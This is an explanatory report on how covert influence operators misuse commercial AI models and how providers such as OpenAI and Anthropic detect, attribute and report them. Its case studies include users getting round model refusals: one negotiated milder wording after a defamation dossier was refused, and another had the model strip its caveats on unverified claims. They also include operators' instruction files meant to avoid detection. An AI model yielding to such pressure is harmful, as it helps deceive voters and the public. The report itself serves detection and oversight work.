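# Detecting and Publicly Reporting Covert Influence Operations: The Duties of AI Model Providers

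## What covert influence misuse is and what a model provider can see

A covert influence operation is a deceptive effort to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political parties and hired firms ran such operations through front organisations and planted newspaper articles long before fake social media accounts or generative AI existed. Their staff now also use commercial AI models, mostly for ordinary office work such as planning, drafting, translating and reporting results to their managers.

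People who run covert influence operations now use AI models, which puts model providers, a new kind of company, in a position to notice them. A model provider runs an AI model and gives others access through an app or an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to the model. The provider receives the operator's instructions in the operator's own words. Since 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have banned users who run these operations and published threat reports, their own accounts of the misuse they found and acted on.

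### Where the line runs

The two companies define the problem differently. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them". OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) gave the same definition without the word "deceptive".

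Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which followed in September, defines "influence operations" more broadly, to include efforts to manipulate "the information environment" with the intent to "deceive, distort, or covertly influence" people. It adds that operators "typically" conceal the origin, sponsorship or coordination of these efforts, whereas OpenAI's definition requires concealment.

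This changes what each company counts. One of Anthropic's cases concerns an employee of a Russian state-owned outlet who used Claude to write tickers, screen captions and voice-over scripts for broadcast. Viewers of a state channel can know whose channel it is, so the case would fit OpenAI's wording only through the word "intentions", which is vague enough to cover many cases. The two companies' totals therefore don't measure the same thing and can't be meaningfully added or compared.

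Covert influence misuse is better defined by whether the operator conceals who they are, because without that condition the category would include a lot of legitimate speech. An embassy that posts its government's view under its own name is making open propaganda, and readers can discount it because they know the source. A party that buys two hundred attack lines from an agency and publishes them under its own name is campaigning, however nasty the lines are. Someone who tells his followers the wrong election date has spread a falsehood without hiding who he is.

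A covert operation also doesn't need false content. The operation in OpenAI's August report promoted a supposed institute whose website carried real scholarship. Investigators sampled 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some of them credited to the wrong author. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes activity about the building of data centres in the United States, which Americans were already arguing about. OpenAI objected that operators of Chinese origin had joined the argument while hiding their identities and motives.

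A provider will not find a covert campaign by fact-checking the output, and a single request seldom reveals one. A request for fifty short posts praising an energy minister might come from the minister's own press office. Whether the posts are covert depends on which accounts publish them, and those accounts are on another company's service.

### Who runs these operations

"State-linked" can mean that a government runs an operation, pays for it, or only shares its aims, and each claim needs different evidence. State bodies include police forces, ministries and official propaganda institutes. State media are a separate kind of operator because they already have an audience and editors. They use the model for sub-editing in newsrooms that would exist without it.

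Some firms run covert influence operations for paying clients. Anthropic traced a network of about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency and suspected clients with a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but could not confirm who had commissioned the work. Hiring a firm can thus hide the client even from an investigator who can read the firm's prompts. The accounts involved may also do commercial work unrelated to politics. OpenAI (2025) found one set of users producing political material for African audiences alongside advertisements for unlicensed online gambling.

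Domestic political operators try to influence voters in their own country, for or against the government. Anthropic's examples are a Kenyan who requested tweets in batches of exactly 50 and a man in rural Bangladesh who automated fake news in favour of a party that had lost power. Domestic operators write in the local language from a local address, while foreign operators often show signs of being elsewhere, such as using a VPN (a service that masks where a user connects from) or writing prompts in a language their audience does not speak. Exile movements fall between the two. Anthropic linked one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition group whose members abroad were addressing Iranians inside and outside the country.

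### One campaign, from plan to report

Suppose a ministry wants voters in a neighbouring country to turn against the lease of a port to a rival power. It pays a marketing firm, which assigns five people to the job and gives them a few chatbot subscriptions and an API key.

They start by asking the model for a plan that covers which voters already dislike the lease, which grievances to attach to it, and what to post in which week. The provider receives this request in plain language. The distribution platforms (the social networks, messaging services and websites where the content will appear) have nothing to examine yet, and an outside researcher has no reason to look. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a real request of this kind. A user whom the company associates with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician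 Sanae Takaichi, with six lines of attack, one of which involved fake email accounts posing as foreign residents.

Next the firm has the model invent forty residents of the port city to serve as the apparent speakers, with jobs, opinions and typing habits, and registers accounts in their names. The provider has the biographies but can't see the accounts. The platform can see those, along with their sign-up times, phone numbers and network addresses. A researcher can see only the public profiles, though these can be enough to raise suspicion. The French agency's network included more than 250 commenting accounts, most of them created within the same two months and many with AI-generated portraits.

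A provider gets its richest evidence when operators use its model to draft posts, and their instructions reveal more than the posts do. A request for fifty complaints about harbour fees, each in a different resident's voice and with no trace of a common author, stands out even though a single complaint would be unremarkable. In OpenAI's August case, the operators told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clue that they were Russian, the kind of instruction that platforms and researchers never see.

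The firm's staff write their briefs in their own language and ask for posts in the languages of neighbouring countries. The provider sees both the briefs and the posts, while everyone else sees only the posts. When operators translate by some other means, signs of the translation can appear in the published text. The institute's website in the August case called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for a traffic light in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An attentive reader could have noticed this without seeing any prompts.

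Once someone posts the text on a social media platform, that platform has the best evidence, such as which accounts log in from the same place, which ones post within seconds of each other, and how many real people respond. Researchers and the provider can study only the public part of this, though the provider has the advantage of knowing which words to search for. In a case from the same February report, OpenAI took seven tweets that a user had generated with one prompt and found six of them on X, under six different accounts. Their view counts ranged from 57 to over 150,000. OpenAI could not establish how the text had got from its user to those accounts.

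Weeks into a campaign, the firm running it may paste its figures into the model and ask for a report to send the client. This gives the provider a second look at the operation, which no one else gets without a leak. For example, ChatGPT refused to help a user plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the same user later asked it to polish a status report. OpenAI learned from this that the campaign had gone ahead, and the report named hashtags that investigators could look up.

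Operators' internal reports can make up most of what a provider sees of an influence operation. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Russian operators working on Latin America used the chatbot mainly to write to their superiors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, produced much of what the operators' front organisation published. People write such reports to please their superiors, and these operators took credit for events they had not caused, so a provider that reads the reports still has to find out what happened.

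A model provider can see an influence operation early but loses sight of it later because people use the model for work that comes before publication. Once the model has returned the text, the provider cannot trace where it goes. The customer may edit it, mix it with human writing, pass it to a contractor or throw it away. Anthropic says its visibility ends once an operation is live. After that, it relies on open-source research, data from other companies and public reporting.

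This is a tendency, and it has exceptions. Several operators in Anthropic's cases had added Claude to production lines that were already running, so the company first saw those operations when they were underway. In the case with the Iranian exile group, operators had Claude imitate a real activist on Telegram and hold live conversations with his contacts, so the deception itself took place through the model. If operators hand more of their posting to AI agents, which can carry out tasks through other software, providers will probably see more of it than they do now.

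At every stage, though, a provider sees only the work an operator brings to it. For example, OpenAI's models did not write the articles on the fake institute's website. The Bangladeshi operator used Claude to write prompts for images that another company's model presumably generated.

### Five ways to reach a model

How much of the port campaign a provider could reconstruct also depends on how the firm reached the model.

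| Form of access | Who holds the prompts | What the provider can examine |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's own app | The provider | Account details and whole conversations |
| The provider's API | The provider, for a limited time or only for some features | Requests from a customer's software, often without the person behind them |
| Resale through a cloud company | The provider or the cloud company, depending on the product | As with the API, or only what the cloud company passes on |
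| A contract under which the provider stores no prompts | The customer | Automated verdicts, without the text |
| Open weights on the operator's own machines | The operator | Nothing |

An app gives the provider the longest record. When a user deletes a conversation in one of Anthropic's business apps, Anthropic removes it from its systems within 30 days. But if its classifiers (automated systems that sort content by type) flag a chat as breaking the rules, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. An investigator can follow an account with flagged chats over a whole election season.

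Providers keep API records for less time. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. If nobody suspects a campaign for a year, most of its early drafts may therefore be gone by the time anyone looks. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not keep conversation content by default, but it requires 30-day retention for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The influence operations in its September report used the smaller Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which this requirement does not cover.

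Another drawback of API traffic is that the customer may be a software company with thousands of users whom the provider cannot tell apart. One advantage is that automated requests follow a regular pattern. The Bangladeshi operator's program, for example, asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts every time.

When a model is sold through a cloud company, the provider's ability to see misuse depends on which company processes the data. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, or through the version that Google manages, the cloud company processes the data, and any retained prompts stay in its environment. When the customer uses Claude Platform on AWS, also sold through Amazon, Anthropic processes the data itself. The same campaign on the same model could therefore be visible to Anthropic's investigators or hidden from them, depending on which product the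 customer bought.

Hospitals, banks and other customers with confidential data have good reason to want contracts under which the provider doesn't store prompts, but these contracts make influence operations harder to detect. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the existing checks under these contracts judge each interaction by itself, so a single post about harbour fees will pass. A newer system, Private Safety Processing, looks for patterns across related interactions while the customer keeps control of the content. OpenAI's staff receive the category and severity of an alert but none of the text. That might be enough to justify a ban, but unless the customer agreed to share the material, an investigator could not search X for matching tweets, which is how the company tied its users to real accounts in February. Anthropic also keeps its classifiers'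 results under such contracts.

Both companies require approval for these terms, so an operator with a throwaway account is unlikely to get them, but a marketing platform that serves such operators among its many customers might.

With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the developer has no account to ban or log to read. If the firm running the operation rents the model from an inference host, a company that runs models for paying customers, the host has the account and any logs instead. If the firm uses its own machines, as the Chinese operators in OpenAI's February report apparently did for part of their work, only the platforms and outside researchers can detect the operation.

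Anyone who wants to set duties for these companies faces three questions. What must a provider look for, given that a single request rarely shows that a campaign is covert? How can outsiders check a threat report when its main evidence is prompts that only the provider has read? And how much of this oversight is still possible once operators run the models themselves?

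## What AI companies have reported since 2024

Most of what the public knows about covert influence operations that use commercial AI models comes from about fifteen threat reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company chose its own dates, cases and level of detail. The reports are useful for understanding how individual operations work, but much less useful as statistics, because nobody outside the companies knows what the companies left out.

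### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's first report, in February 2024, was a joint disclosure with Microsoft about five state-affiliated hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had closed accounts linked to several influence operations, and said its services had not significantly increased their audiences. BTW Media's *OpenAI thwarts 5 covert influence operations using AI models* lists five operations, with operators from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. OpenAI reported one more operation, from Iran, that August.

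For the next year and a half the company mostly published large collections that mixed influence operations with hacking and fraud. OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) came out in October, a month before the American presidential election, and covered more than 20 operations of all kinds. In February 2025 OpenAI described two Chinese cases that it named "Peer Review", apparently a surveillance project, and "Sponsored Discontent", whose operators generated anti-American material. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), from June, described ten cases, including comment spam apparently from the Philippines and influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. The October edition, also titled *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), returned to a Russian operation that the company had first exposed a year earlier.

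In 2026 OpenAI moved towards shorter reports, each on one subject. After a February collection that included four influence cases, it published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June, the report on the fake Burke Institute in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October. OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

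Anthropic has published less often. Its first threat report, in March 2025, contained one influence case. Its August and November reports that year dealt with hacking and fraud. In September 2026 it published nine influence cases in a report that also covered surveillance, scams, weapons and other misuse.

| Company | Published (period covered, where known) | Influence cases | Countries named as origin | Indicators, where known |
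|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, with Microsoft | February 2024 | None (five hacking groups) | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | – |
| OpenAI | May 2024 (three months) | 5 | China, Iran, Israel, Russia | – |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | 1 | Iran | – |
| OpenAI | October 2024 (the year to date) | Some of more than 20 cases of all kinds | Iran, Russia and others | – |
| OpenAI | February 2025 | At least 1 | China | – |
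| OpenAI | June 2025 | Some of 10 cases of all kinds | China, Iran, Philippines, Russia | – |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | At least 2 | China, Russia | Some account names |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | 4 | China, in one case | – |
| OpenAI | June 2026 | 2 | China | Screenshots, no list |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | 1 | Russia | Names of a website and some channels, no list |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | 2 | Iran, Russia | Name of a front organisation |
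| Anthropic | March 2025 | 1 | None confirmed | – |
| Anthropic | August and November 2025 | None | – | – |
| Anthropic | September 2026 (December 2025 to August 2026) | 9 | Bangladesh, France, Iran, Kenya, Russia, Turkey, United Arab Emirates, plus an exile movement | Lists for most cases |
| Google | January 2025 | No count by operation | China, Iran, Russia | – |

The two companies' latest reports differ most in the information they give other investigators. Anthropic published domains, account handles and hosting addresses for most of its cases, so that platforms and researchers can search for them. OpenAI's three reports since June mostly rely on screenshots and names mentioned in the text. Antoniuk noted that in October OpenAI did not identify any of the outlets that had published articles by fake journalists.

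### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers and propagandists, reported in January 2025 on how state-backed groups had used the company's Gemini model. Iranian operators accounted for about three quarters of the use by influence operators. Google grouped its findings by country and by task, such as research, translation and writing, rather than by operation. This helps readers learn what these groups ask for, but it doesn't give outsiders a list of cases to compare with OpenAI's or to look up on a social network. Google's update in November 2025 was mostly about malware.

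Microsoft publishes a good deal about influence operations, but little of it concerns its own AI products. During the 2024 American election campaign, its Threat Analysis Center published several reports on Russian, Iranian and Chinese efforts. These reports covered activity that its analysts had found on websites and social networks, rather than users Microsoft had banned from its Copilot chatbot.

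Meta, as the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has reported on influence operations for much longer than the AI companies. From 2018 it regularly announced that it had removed networks of accounts for "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", its term for accounts that work together to mislead people about who they are. Its reports described where each network came from, how its accounts behaved, how many there were and how many people followed them. Meta also makes AI models, but its reports cover what people post on its platforms and include little about what users ask those models to do.

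OpenAI adopted much of this form and hired some of the people who had developed it. According to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025), its principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, had been global lead of threat intelligence at Meta and, before that, the first head of investigations at Graphika, a company that maps social networks. Investigators of social media commonly sort their evidence into actors, behaviour and content. OpenAI's case studies have used headings such as "Actor", "Behavior" and "Completions" (the technical word for a model's answers), followed by "Impact".

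The evidence under those headings is different, however, because a model provider has prompts rather than the accounts and followers a social network can count. In May 2024, OpenAI and Meta were both dealing with Stoic, an Israeli firm. KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel* reports that the operation used AI to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X and to invent biographies for fake accounts, and that Meta banned Stoic and sent it a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI could explain how Stoic produced its material, while Meta could remove the accounts that posted it.

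That division of labour depends on the social networks continuing to report, but they now report less than they used to. Twitter (now X) used to release archives of posts from state-linked operations, but stopped after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. Meta used to report every quarter, but has not kept to that schedule since its report for the first quarter of 2025, which covered networks from China, Iran and Romania. In 2025, Google was still publishing a regular bulletin listing the influence networks it removed from YouTube. OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigators find a large share of their matching posts on X, so an official archive would now be most useful there.

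### The providers that do not report

xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot do not appear to have published anything comparable, at least through the end of 2025. They may still be looking for influence operations, since a company can ban an operator without reporting it publicly.

Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot release open-weight models, but they also run their own apps or APIs, and for those they are in much the same position as OpenAI. The three Chinese companies have a further reason for silence, because exposing an operation by a Chinese police bureau would carry a risk for them that an American company doesn't face. xAI, which makes Grok, merged with X in 2025, so one corporate group holds both the chatbot's prompts and the social network's posts. It could therefore follow an operation further than OpenAI or Anthropic can.

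The table includes ChatGPT and Claude because their makers publish cases. It does not show that propagandists prefer these models. A provider with no published cases might have no customers running influence operations, might not investigate, or might choose not to disclose what it finds, and an outsider cannot tell which. If journalists or legislators hold a published case against the company that found it, they will reward companies that don't investigate.

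### A network for hire, March 2025

The operator in Anthropic's first influence case sold its services to several clients with unrelated aims. It used more than 100 personas on Facebook and X to promote or attack interests in Europe, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Kenya.

The operator used Claude to write the personas' comments and, more unusually, to choose whether each persona should comment on, like, share or ignore a given post. The operator kept a structured record of each persona, including its political leanings and history. A human manager would otherwise make these choices account by account. Tens of thousands of real accounts had some contact with the network, but none of its content went viral. The operator seemed to prefer long-lasting accounts to widely shared posts. Anthropic thought the campaigns resembled the work of state-affiliated operators, but could not confirm that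 a government had paid for any of them.

OpenAI later tied this network to the actor behind "A2Z", a case it had reported in October 2024, so the same operator had used both companies' models. It may have moved to Anthropic's models after OpenAI banned it, or it may have been using both all along.

### An election platform for Malaysia, September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a company that used Claude to build an entire platform for manipulating elections, mainly in Malaysia, and sold access to it. Anthropic linked the account to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology firm in Istanbul. The firm publicly presented the platform as a tool against disinformation, but its own documents advertised it as "military-grade".

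The platform combined census figures, electoral data and millions of voter records to profile all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. It looked for the places where arguments about race, religion and royalty would have the most effect. It also managed about a thousand fake accounts on X. New accounts behaved like ordinary users for a warm-up period before the operators used them, and the software regularly changed the accounts' cookies and network addresses so that X would be less likely to link them. Customers could set how many artificial views a target should receive. One request was for a million views for the sitting prime minister's account, though Anthropic does not claim that he or his staff made it.

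The operators had Claude rewrite articles from real Malaysian newspapers several times, then published them under invented bylines on a fake news site, *Malaysia Pulse*. The site also reprinted articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without naming them. The operators produced dossiers of allegations to use against an opposition politician and several civil-society organisations. Anthropic describes the allegations as entirely made up. Claude refused some of this work and identified one dossier as material for political defamation. The user then negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same capability.

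It is much less clear whether the platform worked. Its dashboards recorded likes and views in the millions for one senior official, but these were the seller's own figures, which it had reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic could not check them. Anthropic found the material on several platforms but saw no sign that it had spread to real communities. An associated YouTube channel had posted one video. The firm also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. The software and the thousand accounts existed, but the case is better evidence of what is for sale than of any effect on Malaysian voters.

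### A news desk for Russian state media, September 2026

Four other accounts in the same report belonged to people who worked for or with Russian state media and already had an audience. They used Claude to produce media content. One of them was the employee who prepared text for television.

Another of the four was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state-owned Sputnik network. This person used Claude to turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and posts by opposition figures into articles in Russian. The articles ran on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Several other Russian and Moldovan outlets then repeated them, so a reader who compared outlets would seem to find independent confirmation. Before Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, the same person spread fabricated claims about President Maia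 Sandu. A contractor did similar work in Spanish for Latin America, turning Telegram posts into articles for Sputnik en Español and supplying content to a channel that posed as independent local commentary.

In one case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to remove the caveats and present everything as confirmed. That instruction is the best evidence in this case that the user intended to deceive, and only the provider had it.

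Anthropic has high confidence that the material reached Russian state-owned and state-funded media. It matched the material to one Telegram post with about 2,000 views, a post on Sputnik Africa's X account, and some text that went to air, but it could not estimate what share of the outlets' output passed through Claude. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so Anthropic banned the person writing about Sandu at least two months after Moldovans had voted.

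### What the cases have in common

**Hired operators.** A firm that sells influence hides its clients and spares them the trouble of building an operation. The first trend Anthropic names is influence sold as a service, and OpenAI thought the Iranian operation in its October report was probably commercial. The published numbers are weak evidence that such work is growing. One of OpenAI's first five cases, in May 2024, involved the for-hire firm Stoic, and at least three of Anthropic's nine in September 2026 involved people who also did commercial marketing or sold their tools. That difference is too small to establish a trend, especially between two companies with different habits.

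One of the more consistent findings is that operators need office paperwork. In June 2025, OpenAI reported on a Chinese operation it called "Sneer Review". The users generated dozens of Chinese-language comments attacking *Reversed Front*, a Taiwanese game about resistance to the Chinese Communist Party, and then a long article claiming that the game had met with a widespread backlash. OpenAI found that they also had ChatGPT write what looked like internal policy documents and performance reviews. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Russians behind the October 2026 case discussed pay scales and dismissals. The operators Anthropic reported asked for doctrine manuals, target databases, employment contracts and scoring rules for ranking staff.

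A provider that screens only for propaganda would miss most of this. A performance review looks harmless, but it may contain the names of the organisation, its managers and its targets, which the finished posts are designed to hide.

In several of Anthropic's cases, operators used software to run the model instead of typing requests into a chat window. Some, like the Bangladeshi operator, had a program call the model in fixed batches. Others stored their instructions in files that the model read at the start of each session, including political doctrine, approved sources, banned words and ways of avoiding detection. Some operators reused these files almost word for word over hundreds of sessions. With such a file, the people producing content did not need to coordinate or even know one another, and one operator was preparing a course to teach the method. Reusing a file also makes sessions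 look alike, which gives investigators a pattern to search for.

According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), the notice that introduced its February report, operators combine AI with websites and social media accounts and sometimes use different models at different stages. The five operations OpenAI reported in May 2024 had also mixed AI text with human writing. A single provider can therefore infer little about an operation's size from how much of the work it sees.

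**Small audiences.** Few of the campaigns found many readers. OpenAI's figures for "Stop News", the Russian operation it revisited in October 2025, are typical. The main X account of the operation's "Newstop Africa" brand had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. The most popular TikTok video had 63,300 views, and 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 in total, but OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the press had cited them.

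OpenAI and Anthropic both rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, whose six categories rise as content spreads beyond the operation's own accounts. Anthropic rated eight of its nine cases in September 2026: one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. It did not rate the case of the Russian state-media writers. Few of OpenAI's cases had risen above Category One or Two, according to Johnson, until the company rated its October 2026 cases Five and Four.

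Nimmo's explanation in 2024, as KQED reported it, was that AI helps with volume and translation but doesn't solve the problem of distribution. The later cases support him, because operations tended to reach more people through outlets that already had an audience. Anthropic found the widest real audiences where state media distributed the material by radio, satellite and television. Bot Mutiny found a similar pattern in the 30 operations OpenAI reported, where those that got their material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

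These low numbers are only partly reassuring. Some are low because Anthropic stopped several operations before they had time to build an audience. View and share counts, high or low, also don't show whether a campaign persuaded anyone. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats it as an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion at all, even as AI increases their quantity and quality.

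### What the counts cannot show

Anthropic published one influence case in March 2025 and nine in September 2026. The increase may reflect more customers, better detection, or a decision to give the subject a chapter, so it doesn't establish that influence operations became nine times as common. The company describes its cases as the "most notable and novel" it has identified and warns that they aren't typical misuse.

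The number of published cases equals the number of operations using the provider's models, multiplied by the share the provider finds (the detection rate) and the share of those it publishes. Suppose 40 operations use a company's models in each of two years. In the first year, its investigators find ten, and it publishes four. In the second, better tools help them find 20, and it publishes eight. The published count has doubled, although misuse has not changed. Conversely, a company that cuts its investigations team will appear to have reduced misuse.

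OpenAI's figures do not show a rise. It reported thirty operations in two and a half years, or one a month. Its reports of February, June, August and October 2026 cover nine operations in total, which is about the same rate for the year to early October. The company published more often in 2026 and put fewer cases in each report, which can give newspaper readers the impression of a surge.

What counts as "a case" can also vary. Anthropic treats three Iranian accounts, at three different propaganda institutions, as one case, and the four Russian state-media accounts as another, although different people ran those four for different audiences. If it had counted each of these accounts separately, its nine cases would have been fourteen. Neither way of counting is wrong, but switching from one to the other would raise the total by more than half even if the underlying activity stayed the same.

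Adding the companies' counts together makes the problem worse, because some operators appear in both companies' records. The for-hire network of March 2025 is one example. The Kenyan case may be another, since Anthropic found it after OpenAI passed on a tip about users who had returned to ChatGPT after a ban. Even within one company's reports, "Stop News" appears in both October 2024 and October 2025, so adding up the cases in each report counts it twice.

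The list of countries needs similar care. China, Russia and Iran appear repeatedly, and there is independent evidence that all three run large-scale influence operations. But OpenAI describes its mission as stopping "authoritarian regimes and their proxies" from using AI to interfere in democratic societies, and investigators tend to find what they are looking for. Anthropic's September cases, with operators in France, Turkey, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, suggest that operations come from a wider range of countries. None of the 2026 reports describes an operation by the American government or an American political campaign. There may have been none on these services, or the companies may have missed them or found some and not published them.

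A single published case can still show that something exists. The Malaysian case is good evidence that a firm was selling this sort of platform in 2026. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has released the figures needed to show that such firms are becoming more common. Those figures are the numbers of suspected operations each company investigated, confirmed and did not disclose, counted the same way each year.

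## How a provider detects an operation

Two of the nine influence cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 began with a tip from outside the company. Anthropic credits two more to its internal detections and the other five to its own investigations, but doesn't explain what prompted those investigations.

The work then follows much the same order each time. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company's investigators operate, lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. An investigator starts from one suspicious account, looks for others run by the same people, reads a sample of their requests to the model, searches the internet for what the model produced, and bans the accounts. The company then builds an automatic check for the pattern.

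### Where leads come from

Classifiers can cover the most traffic because they can score every exchange as it happens. But they work poorly against influence operations if they score one conversation at a time, since a single request seldom reveals a covert campaign.

Classifiers also flag harmless conversations and miss harmful ones. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's classifiers with a model's ratings of how concerning 500,000 conversations were. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers had flagged job seekers who wanted help with their résumés, programmers with questions about security, and people discussing combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons. They had also often missed sexually explicit text when a user asked for a translation of it. The comparison treated the model's ratings as correct, so some of these errors may be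 the model's own, and Anthropic has had two years to improve the classifiers since. Still, influence operators routinely translate text, and a classifier that is less reliable on translations would miss a lot of that work.

Account records show who might be behind the requests. In a hacking case from October 2025, OpenAI found that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. A provider can use a record like this only if it has something to compare it with, such as addresses from an earlier case. Operators can also switch accounts and disguise where they connect from, so an unremarkable record is only weak evidence that an account is legitimate.

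Clio, a tool Anthropic described in 2024, looks for patterns across many conversations without anyone having to read them all. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups similar descriptions, and a second model gives each group a title and a summary. An analyst can look through the titles without knowing in advance what to search for. A run over 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

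Tamkin and colleagues report that Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts belonged to a coordinated spam network, which the company removed. An influence operation with many accounts would look similar in Clio's results. However, none of the three abusive networks in the paper was an influence operation, so the evidence that Clio can find one is indirect.

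Clio also has limits in detecting influence operations. It groups behaviour that recurs across many conversations, so it may miss a careful person using one account. It can't establish what a user intends, and it leaves out customers whose contracts forbid storage. Anthropic keeps the number of groups secret because an operator could use it to work out how much activity would go unnoticed. In tests on invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, but 84% when the subjects were harmful. The language tests covered 15 languages, but not Bengali or Persian, which operators used in three of the September 2026 cases.

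Anthropic also has a model summarise individual interactions and then summarise the summaries. This is meant to catch harm that is only apparent across many requests, such as the work of a click farm, a business that produces fake clicks and likes in bulk. Human reviewers can then go straight to the conversations that look worst.

Tips can alert a provider to operations that look ordinary in its own data. In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to produce daily content for Radio Lengo Songo. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary company Wagner, had found that Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. Most of the content looked like the work of an ordinary local journalist. Anthropic began its review after a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, whose reporting independently confirmed who was involved.

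The prompts then revealed details that a radio listener could not have known. The user had told Claude to work pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories. Claude had also written staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent", and the user had it score employees' articles and recommend whom to dismiss.

The Kenyan case started with a tip from a competitor, OpenAI, about banned users who had come back. Anthropic then searched its own service and found the operator.

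A lead sometimes passes through several companies, each adding information. In August 2024, Microsoft published the web domains of an Iranian operation that it called STORM-2035. According to OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), the company used Microsoft's report to find related ChatGPT accounts, then discovered that the same people were writing posts for X and Instagram. OpenAI shared this with other companies, and Meta confirmed that the operation's Instagram account was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland, a connection nobody had made publicly before.

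Tips have their own bias, because they depend on what outsiders already watch. An organisation that studies Wagner will mostly send tips about Wagner. A country where few researchers or journalists study influence operations will produce few tips, however many operations target it.

### From one account to a cluster

Once an investigator has a lead, they have to find out which other accounts belong to the same operator. The man behind the Bangladeshi operation rotated through 29 Claude accounts. He used a program he had named "fake_news_3.py", which requested the same fixed batch of headlines, stories and image prompts each time. He generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. Spread evenly, that would be three or four batches per account, too few for any one account to look like it was mass-producing news. Anthropic doesn't explain exactly how it connected the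 accounts, but 29 unrelated customers would be unlikely to request identical batches.

In the LKM Company case, which involved a French advertising agency, the investigators started with a single Claude account and found a network of about 70 news sites. The sites looked independent, but someone in France had registered all their domains within ten weeks in mid-2025, and they shared one hosting set-up. An identifier in that set-up linked the network to the account. The prompts also shared a template, with the same data format, exact character limits and three or four internal links for every article. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another.

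The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation early, before it could build a real audience. But the report covers bans from December 2025, so the sites ran for at least eleven weeks after the day of the matching articles.

Shared infrastructure is strong evidence, but some clusters have none. The accounts in the Iranian exile movement case shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination. Anthropic connected them partly because the same working instructions appeared in every workspace. Shared instructions are weaker evidence, because people can copy them from one another. For example, one operator was preparing a course, and two of its students could look like one cluster without ever having met.

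A large cluster can contain more conversations than anyone has time to read, so investigators work from samples. If they read only the conversations that a classifier flagged, an account that mostly does commercial work will look as if it produces only propaganda. OpenAI's staff have also used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarise what hackers had asked it. The company said in 2024 that its tools had cut some steps from days to minutes, but that the work still needed human judgement throughout.

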